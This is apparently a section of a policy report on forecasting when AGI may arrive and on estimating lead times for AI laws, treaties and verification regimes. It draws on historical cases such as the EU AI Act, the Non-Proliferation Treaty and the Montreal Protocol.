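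The review found a lack of evidence about long-range forecasts, which does not show that they fail. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried a simpler test. Arb Research scored hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Nearly all the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke did about as well, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, helped by safe predictions such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky called the three "mediocre" but not hopeless, and expected today's forecasts about AI to do better because people have put much more work into them.

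Dan Luu disagreed. Luu assessed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. According to a summary on the EA Forum, Luu concluded that their record was quite bad and counted this against current efforts to predict the distant future. Karnofsky admits that nobody has a benchmark for a good score, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Even with an agreed hit rate, a planner would still not know how wide a range to put around 2050.

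### A 25-year test with proper scores

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of these problems. Forty-seven forecasters, surveyed in 1988 and 1997, estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

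Each forecast received a Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic | Years ahead | Same probability for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
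|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The third column shows the score a forecaster would get by using the rate at which such events actually occurred as the probability for every case. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so beating this score takes some skill. Specialists in nuclear weapons beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years, but specialists in border disputes did no better than their colleagues from other fields.

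The same team's reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters ranked events that happened above events that didn't. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. Nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25. Scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. One explanation is that a country needs particular technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders move for many different local reasons.

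The study included only 15 nuclear specialists across both rounds. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give them a fair chance. A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

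Some parts of an AI forecast, such as chip prices and the computing power companies buy, resemble the nuclear questions because they change fairly steadily, for reasons economists understand. The arrival of AGI also depends on discoveries nobody has made yet and on whether AI research speeds itself up, so it is more like the border questions, or even the question about war.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see predictive value in computing trends, investors' bets, and scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and training and its performance. They have more confidence in the general shift towards earlier dates than in any particular year, because the choice of definition or wording can change the year so much. They also note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, and that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check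 their accuracy against.

### The habit of predicting 20 years

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions. The dates often differed by 50 years, and predictors tended to choose dates 15 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same clustering.

The paper became best known for another claim, that AI experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, and they accepted this. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Because of the misreading, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts.

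The clustering remained after the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictors again, 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The share was 54% among researchers who worked on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. Armstrong and Sotala had also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They found little support for it, as only 22% of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

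A date around 2050 is now just inside the band, about 20 years ahead, that predictors have favoured for 70 years. So was the AI researchers' 2047 when they gave it in 2023. Either date could still be right, because a forecast in that band has to be right at some point. But someone without strong evidence who wants a date that sounds serious and can't be checked soon would probably choose one in the same band. A planner should therefore give more weight to a mid-century date that comes with an argument, such as Erdil's, than to one without.

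Armstrong and Sotala also explained why experience might not help. Experts develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has found out yet. The two also argued that it is much easier to predict when hard work will be finished than when an insight will come. For example, nobody could sensibly name a date for solving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

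### How far the dates have moved

Between 2020 and 2025, Metaculus's expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Five years of that drop are just the passage of time. The other 40 come from the forecast date moving from around 2070 to around 2030. Forecasts in the survey of AI researchers moved almost as abruptly between 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people came forward 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the automation of every occupation came forward 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

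Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, pushed their dates later during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Several others who publish regular updates did the same, though their definitions of AGI differ and some have changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's August forecast, moved the dates slightly earlier again.

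Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to news, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and expects to say 50% next year already has reason to say 50%. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests a group is reacting too slowly, though it could also mean the news has happened to favour one side. The forecasts from the researchers' survey and Metaculus look more like such a run than those of the forecasters who reversed course.

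For a planner, the size of shifts in a forecast matters more than their direction. If a well-known median forecast can move 13 years between annual surveys, a law drafted around it could have the wrong deadline before the legislature votes.

### What the latest results say about the forecasters

Shorter forecasts give an early check on the accuracy of people who also make longer ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

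AI has continued to produce mathematical results earlier than expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with AI in November 2026. This early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it favours forecasters who gave a higher probability.

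The evidence from software is harder to interpret. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the latest measured value as about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time over 2019–2025 at around seven months for its main measure, the length at which AI succeeds half the time. At that pace, the 80% length would double to eight hours by about the end of 2026. The panel's median expert, asked in spring 2026, expected it to reach eight hours by 2030.

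These measurements are rough, however. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours on the main measure, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has extrapolated from other test scores to 30–40 hours at 80% reliability for the best models now available. If this estimate is right, AI has already passed the eight-hour mark.

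Naam argues that all these figures overstate AI's abilities, because the test tasks are tidier than real work. Judging by the companies' own records, Google's models seem to reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an increase Naam made to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

But AI has also improved very quickly at some freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the projects still fail, but a plan based on the first score would have been badly out of date within 13 months.

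From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also worked at Anthropic to examine how fast the company was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was nearly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites two economists who think higher spending could explain much of the change.

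The past 18 months provide evidence against forecasts of slow progress on well-defined tests, but less evidence about how soon AI will take over whole occupations, which most of the mid-century dates concern.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord concludes that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and hold broad ones. The argument in Forethought's essay has two parts.

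Well-informed people from different fields, drawing on different evidence, have argued for years about when transformative AI will arrive without converging. Someone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to assume that the people outside it are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time.

The second is that the experts themselves are unsure. Even Kokotajlo, with a median of 2030, has an 80% interval that runs past 2050. Ord also cites leading estimates that Epoch AI gathered in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Nearly all these distributions peak in the fairly near future and have a long tail of later dates.

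Ord's own distribution, with its median of 2038, is wider still, and its shape is easier to see as a yearly chance. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, then over several years it builds up like this:

chance of arrival = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2038, which works out to an average of about 6.5% a year between those dates. He gives 90% by a century from now, so the average after 2038 falls to about 1.8% a year. If 2038 passes without transformative AI, Ord's figures imply that the problem is probably harder than it looked and that the wait could be long.

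Ord thinks some of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while another says 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's distribution. A single published date hides this range, and it can discredit the people who gave it if the year passes without such a transformation.

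### Does disagreement require a wide range?

Disagreement among estimates doesn't always make their average unreliable. If two surveyors measure the same field and differ by a few metres because of careless readings, their average is probably better than either figure, and more surveyors would improve it further. The individual readings would stay just as scattered, but the landowner could be increasingly confident about the size of the field.

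AI forecasters seem to disagree for a different reason. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, which would probably bring AGI around 2030. Erdil expects a shortage of computing power and data to prevent that speedup, which would probably put AGI in the 2040s or later. Neither theory predicts a date halfway between these, so someone who can't tell which is right needs a range that covers both.

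Before widening anything, a planner should remove the part of the disagreement that comes from different definitions, though plenty remains afterwards.

Ord's second point holds even for a planner who rejects the first. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* separates the variation in its forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and finds that each accounts for roughly half. If the same were true of dates for AGI, settling the disagreement would still leave about half the variance. The width of a range is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the range would still be about 71% as wide (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). A planner who relied on the most convincing expert would therefore still have to plan for most of the original range.

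Some experts' forecasts may deserve less weight because of their incentives or the way experts are selected. Company leaders gain from predicting early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes a related bias, in which optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both are reasons to move a forecast date somewhat later but not to ignore it, since a person with a motive to predict an early date may also have good grounds for it.

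A planner has better reason to discount a forecaster's certainty than to dismiss the forecast. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly" no later than 2030. A planner can treat this as evidence for an early date without accepting the "almost certainly", because so many informed people disagree.

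Slow updating is a fair reason to discount in the other direction. One way to adjust is to multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. On the mathematics olympiad, this favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost four to one. But that is one question about one well-defined test. Relying on it alone would give the most weight to whoever always predicts the earliest dates. Until forecasters have a longer record on unrelated questions, it seems hard to justify weighting one careful source more than about twice as heavily as another.

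### Combining two forecasts

The long-range scores offer some guidance on how to combine forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average of everyone's probabilities with a more sophisticated method that tries to work out who knows what. The sophisticated method did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. Both beat most of the individual forecasters. A planner could proceed as follows:

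1. Choose forecasts of similar milestones, made under similar conditions.
2. Turn each one into probabilities for the same set of years.
3. Decide on the weights before seeing the result.
4. Average the probabilities for each year, rather than averaging the median years.
5. Change the weights and see how much the answer moves.

A planner can combine Kokotajlo's forecast with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel because Kokotajlo's milestone, AI that matches top human experts, is close enough to the panel's AGI. However, the panel's dates are somewhat late.

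The panel's overall chances, without the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, are 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line back to zero in spring 2026, when the institute asked the question, gives about 6% by 2030. Kokotajlo gives 50% by 2030 and doesn't reach 90% until after 2050. Adding up Kokotajlo's chances for the present presidential term and the next two gives 76% by January 2037. Filling the gaps by eye gives about 78% by 2039 and 88% by 2050. The calculation for each year is then:

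combined chance = weight × Kokotajlo's chance + (1 − weight) × panel's chance

| By | Kokotajlo | Expert panel | Equal weights | Kokotajlo counts double | Panel counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 6% | 28% | 35% | 21% |
| 2039 | 78% | 20% | 49% | 59% | 39% |
| 2050 | 88% | 40% | 64% | 72% | 56% |

With equal weights, the combined median is about 2040. Averaging the two medians, 2030 and 2057, would give a similar date, 2043 or 2044, but would not show the most important feature of the combined forecast, which is that most of the probability falls outside the two decades between 2030 and 2050. The forecast puts 28% on AGI arriving by 2030 and 36% on it arriving after 2050 or never.

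The 80% interval runs from around 2028 to 2100 or later. The panel gives a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so averaging its forecast equally with Kokotajlo's leaves at least a 10% chance, even if Kokotajlo were certain that AGI would arrive by then.

Changing the weights moves the median considerably, from about 2035 if Kokotajlo's forecast counts double to about 2046 if the panel's does. The chance of AGI by 2050 changes less, from 72% to 56%. Two officials who trust these sources differently could therefore disagree about the median date but agree that AGI by 2050 is more likely than not, though far from certain.

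## Estimating lead times for laws, treaties and institutions

A planner's slack depends on both the forecast date of need and the lead time. For laws and treaties, the lead time is easier to estimate than the date of need, because governments have completed many of them and left dated records. These lead times vary enormously. In June 2026 the US government made an AI company withdraw two models without passing any new law. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force almost 24 years after the first plan for international control. Much of the difference depends on whether the legal powers, staff and equipment already existed.

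### The stages of a governance lead time

A new rule usually goes through six stages before it has its intended effect:

1. Recognition: people with power accept that governments need to act.
2. Proposal: someone puts forward a text or plan to negotiate over.
3. Adoption: a legislature passes the law, or governments sign the treaty.
4. Entry into force: the text becomes binding. A treaty usually has to wait until a set number of countries ratify it.
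5. Application: particular duties begin, often in phases.
6. Capacity: an enforcement body has the people, methods and equipment to catch violations and act on them.

The stages from proposal to application mostly have to happen in order, but a government can build capacity early by hiring engineers or paying for research before anyone has drafted a rule. Drafting can also come before recognition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty that no government has yet asked for.

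Setting up an institution can overlap with bringing a treaty into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, on 8 December 1987. The Pentagon set up an inspection agency the next month, before the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and inspectors were at work in July.

Since capacity can grow alongside the legal stages, the lead time depends on whichever finishes last:

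lead time = the later of (date duties begin, date the enforcer is ready) − start date

Suppose a law takes three years to adopt, its duties begin two years later, and its regulator takes four years to build. If the government starts building the regulator at once, the lead time is five years. If it waits until the law passes, the lead time is seven years, even though the legal timetable is the same.

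### Seven years for the EU AI Act

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political deal in December 2023 and signed the law in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

Most of its duties came later. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The original text set August 2026 for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. If the new dates hold, the two sets of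 high-risk duties will begin about six and a half years and seven and a quarter years after the proposal.

Slow preparation was a large part of the reason. In May 2023, a year before the law passed, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The EU overlapped the stages, but it started work on the standards, the slowest stage, too late.

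The choice of end point affects a lead-time estimate as much as the delay does. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts the time to pass the EU AI Act at over three years. That is right for adoption, but a planner who used it as the lead time for the high-risk rules would underestimate it by about four years.

### Twenty-four years for nuclear control, and fifteen for ozone

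On 14 June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949.

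President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957. In 1958, Ireland began pressing the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It gave countries without nuclear weapons up to two more years to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

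The treaty entered into force 23 years and almost nine months after Baruch's speech. A project that began today and took as long would finish in August 2050. But diplomats did not spend all that time working on one treaty, so the figure is a poor estimate of how long the work takes. The lead time was about 12 years counted from Ireland's first efforts, and under five counted from 1965, when the United States and the Soviet Union both put forward drafts. The longest figure suits a planner who expects the main rivals to reject the first offer. If the planner thinks they already want a deal, the shortest is more suitable.

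One country had tested a nuclear weapon when Baruch spoke, and four more had done so by 1970. The treaty came too late to stop those four, but it was still early enough to affect dozens of others.

Ozone protection went faster. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Formal talks on a convention began in 1982. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set limits and entered into force on 1 January 1989, fourteen and a half years after the first paper.

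| Stage | EU AI Act | Nuclear non-proliferation | Ozone protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | White paper, February 2020 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | First paper, June 1974 |
| Proposal | April 2021 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Talks begin, January 1982 |
| Adoption | June 2024 | July 1968 | September 1987 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | March 1970 | January 1989 |
| Application | February 2025 to August 2028 | Inspection agreements due by 1972 | First limits, July 1989 |
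| Capacity | EU AI Office, early 2024; standards late | IAEA, July 1957 | Fund for poorer countries, 1990 |

These three cases all ended in a binding agreement. Failed efforts have no finishing date, so a list of successes makes governance look quicker than it is. The ozone case also makes slow diplomacy look more adequate than it would be for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. The ozone layer thinned somewhat during fifteen years of talks. In the same time, AI could go through several generations of systems that negotiators had never considered.

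### How governments move quickly

Governments can also act within weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days' access to leading models before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. A legal analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

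The department could act quickly because the legal work was already complete. Congress had passed the current export control law in 2018, and the department had been restricting exports of AI chips since 2022. It also had lawyers, officials and working relationships with the companies. The lead time was almost eight years if counted from the 2018 law, though nobody spent those years preparing for this particular use.

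Using existing powers in this way has limits. Export controls let the government stop a company from supplying a model to foreigners, but they don't specify how to make the model safe. Another administration could drop the practice as easily as this one began it. Outsiders also have trouble judging the arrangement because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework.

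US states have created new duties almost as quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with the same start date.

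California's law took effect just three months after it was signed, but the state's legislators had started work well before that. A stricter bill, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. It took 23 months to get from that first bill to a law in effect. Companies can also mostly carry out the law's duties themselves, since publishing a document doesn't require the state to train anybody. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits, which need auditors who know how to examine a frontier AI company. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives 2028 as the first year for the audits, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

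The EU has also amended its AI Act faster than it wrote it, although CFG expected the Act to be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, it banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban took about a year from proposal to application, whereas the original Act took more than three years just to adopt.

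Crises can shorten the early stages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites the 11 September 2001 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. After the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council took 17 days to order every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism, using powers it had held since 1945. Many countries then needed years to write the laws and train the bank inspectors.

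The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water in August 1963. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they could already detect such tests from outside each other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union. A treaty covering all tests followed only in 1996, and it still isn't in force. The crisis created enough political will to ban only the tests that governments already knew how to monitor.

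A planner can therefore start by listing the actions a government might need to take, such as halting the release of a model, entering a data centre or demanding training records, and noting which law allows each one and who would carry it out. If the law and the staff both exist, the lead time may be weeks. If only the law exists, the lead time is however long it takes to recruit and train the staff. If neither exists, one to three years is a reasonable guess for a simple reporting law, and about seven for a detailed regime like the AI Act's.

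### Verification, the longest item

An international agreement to limit AI would need all of this and verification, meaning a way for the parties to assess each other's compliance. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above some level, each would want to know what programs the chips in the other's data centres were running, which satellite photographs of the buildings can't show.

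Baker and colleagues divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares really is what it claims and follows the rules. They also have to confirm that there is no undeclared work, either in spare hours at known data centres or at hidden ones. The RAND team describes six largely independent ways of doing this, which it calls layers:

- security features inside AI chips
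- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Governments could start the last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical layers rely on things people have yet to invent or build. Someone has to find a way to use the data moving between chips to check that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. Both sides also need a small data centre they can trust, where inspectors can re-run a sample of the work without stealing the model.

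Computer security usually relies on trusting somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company. In this case the designer, the manufacturer and the cloud company might all be helping their government to cheat. This problem is so unusual that most of the specific tasks were receiving little or no work in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and another $2–10 million expected from a 2025 announcement for a broader set, which is very little compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

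The RAND team recommends building and piloting the devices once they are invented, then having the best available attackers, perhaps including intelligence agencies, try to defeat them before they are manufactured in quantity. Some of the early work has begun. Amodo, the hardware firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of AI chips, far short of a national fleet of data centres, and re-runs samples of the chips' work.

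Negotiators then have to agree on how to use the equipment. Detailed proposals already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the nuclear agency's methods to see which could apply to AI. It is harder to decide who may inspect what, what counts as a violation and who settles disputes. Baker and colleagues note that countries may trust a neutral inspectorate more than a rival's inspectors, but that it would probably take longer to set up.

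Each country would also have to change its own law. *Article IX* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would require every party to "create or empower" a domestic agency and to pass or amend laws to make forbidden research punishable. Most countries could empower an existing agency considerably faster than they could create a new one.

### Published estimates of the time needed

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that inspectors could after five years of serious effort. They expect success even on pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification after the same five years.

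*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how long individual verification tools would take to develop. Countries could immediately send inspectors to visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Secure hardware would take one to three years if engineers added it to existing servers and two to five if it needed new chips. Most other methods need years of research, and the report lists several that governments would have to start early, including data centres that both sides trust and better protection against model theft.

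| What would be ready | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections to count chips | Now, if countries grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| A register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Software that recognises types of AI work from signs such as power use | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on rules about data-centre computation | 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

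The estimates differ partly because the tools differ. They also depend on how much access governments allow. A country that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can use cruder equipment. Without inspections, it has to wait for devices that report compliance without revealing secrets. More political will can therefore shorten the technical lead time, but planners can't count on it because governments are likely to find intrusive inspections the hardest part to accept.

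Ord gives a Cold War example of a crude verification method that worked without any new sensor. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to the other's territory, but each needed proof that the other had got rid of them. In Ord's account, someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. In fact, American crews in Arizona often used a heavy falling blade and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

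Ord thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and after politics has shifted enough for governments to consider destroying equipment they have paid for. An AI equivalent might be for each side to destroy the same amount of computing power. Ord objects to people declaring verification impossible after thinking about it for less than a day, but does not claim it is certain to work. This gives planners a reason to fund some of the thinking now, even if they expect no treaty for years.

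### The timetable in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a much quicker timetable. It describes Plan A, a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises a scenario in which Congress passes a minor transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the two governments reach a deal. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each side sends inspectors, and companies pause all new training while technicians fit devices to verify the pause. Most other countries join by the end of the year. Training resumes in 2030 under permanent rules.

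Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology for this could be ready in one to two years. Alexander helped with some of the writing and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

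These dates are best read as a lower limit. The scenario assumes that the US government does what its writers recommend, and according to Hamamoto, they give something like Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists slower or harder verification research as one way the plan could go wrong. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment concedes that many essential systems do not yet exist, and that both sides would still have to trust the first declarations, the devices and the inspectors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes the monitoring in detail but has no procedures for making decisions, so half of the deal still has to be negotiated.

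Past arms talks give a sense of how long that could take. Negotiators on the INF Treaty needed six years, from 1981 to 1987, and ratification took another six months. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the one that covered the bombers, took nine years to negotiate and over three more to enter into force, partly because the Soviet Union broke up in between. A planner can combine these with the technical estimates. If research and negotiation run side by side, the calculation is:

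lead time = the longer of (research, negotiation) + ratification + installation

The table allows one year for installation, about as long as Scher and Thiergart expect it would take to mass-produce simple devices and fit them to existing chips. The fast case uses Alexander's estimate of two years for research and Plan A's one year for dealmaking. The other two cases use the five years from Harack and colleagues for research and the INF and START timetables for dealmaking.

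| Case | Research | Negotiation | Ratification | Installation | Side by side | Research first, then talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, as in Plan A | 2 years | 1 year | None | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Middle, as for INF | 5 years | 6 years | 6 months | 1 year | 7½ years | 12½ years |
| Slow, as for START | 5 years | 9 years | 3 years | 1 year | 13 years | 18 years |

The range is wide, and the nuclear chronology shows that the START case isn't the worst possible. Overlap saves five years in both of the longer cases. But these lead times start only once governments fund the research properly and open talks. Neither has clearly happened, so all five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind in July 2025 may still be ahead.

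Kokotajlo has since moved domestic rules ahead of the deal with China. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal, and said that a deal would be more likely if the United States had already put a good version of the rules into practice at home. Starting at home would also help with lead time, because domestic regulators can use many of the tools that inspectors need abroad.

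Treaties also expire. New START, the successor to the bomber treaty, entered into force in 2011 and expired in 2026, and Russia had already suspended its part in 2023. An AI treaty that began in 2032 and lasted as long would end in 2047, so a planner who expects transformative AI around 2050 should also allow time to renew it.

### Whether early rules will fit

A government that starts early enough to be ready risks regulating the wrong thing. CFG warns that the AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into a path that doesn't match how AI develops. The Act's history supports this worry, since the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

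Numerical limits go out of date especially fast. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that is at the limit today could take only about 4 × 10²² operations in five years (10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵), far below the limit. The Commission can change the figure, but someone there has to notice that it needs changing.

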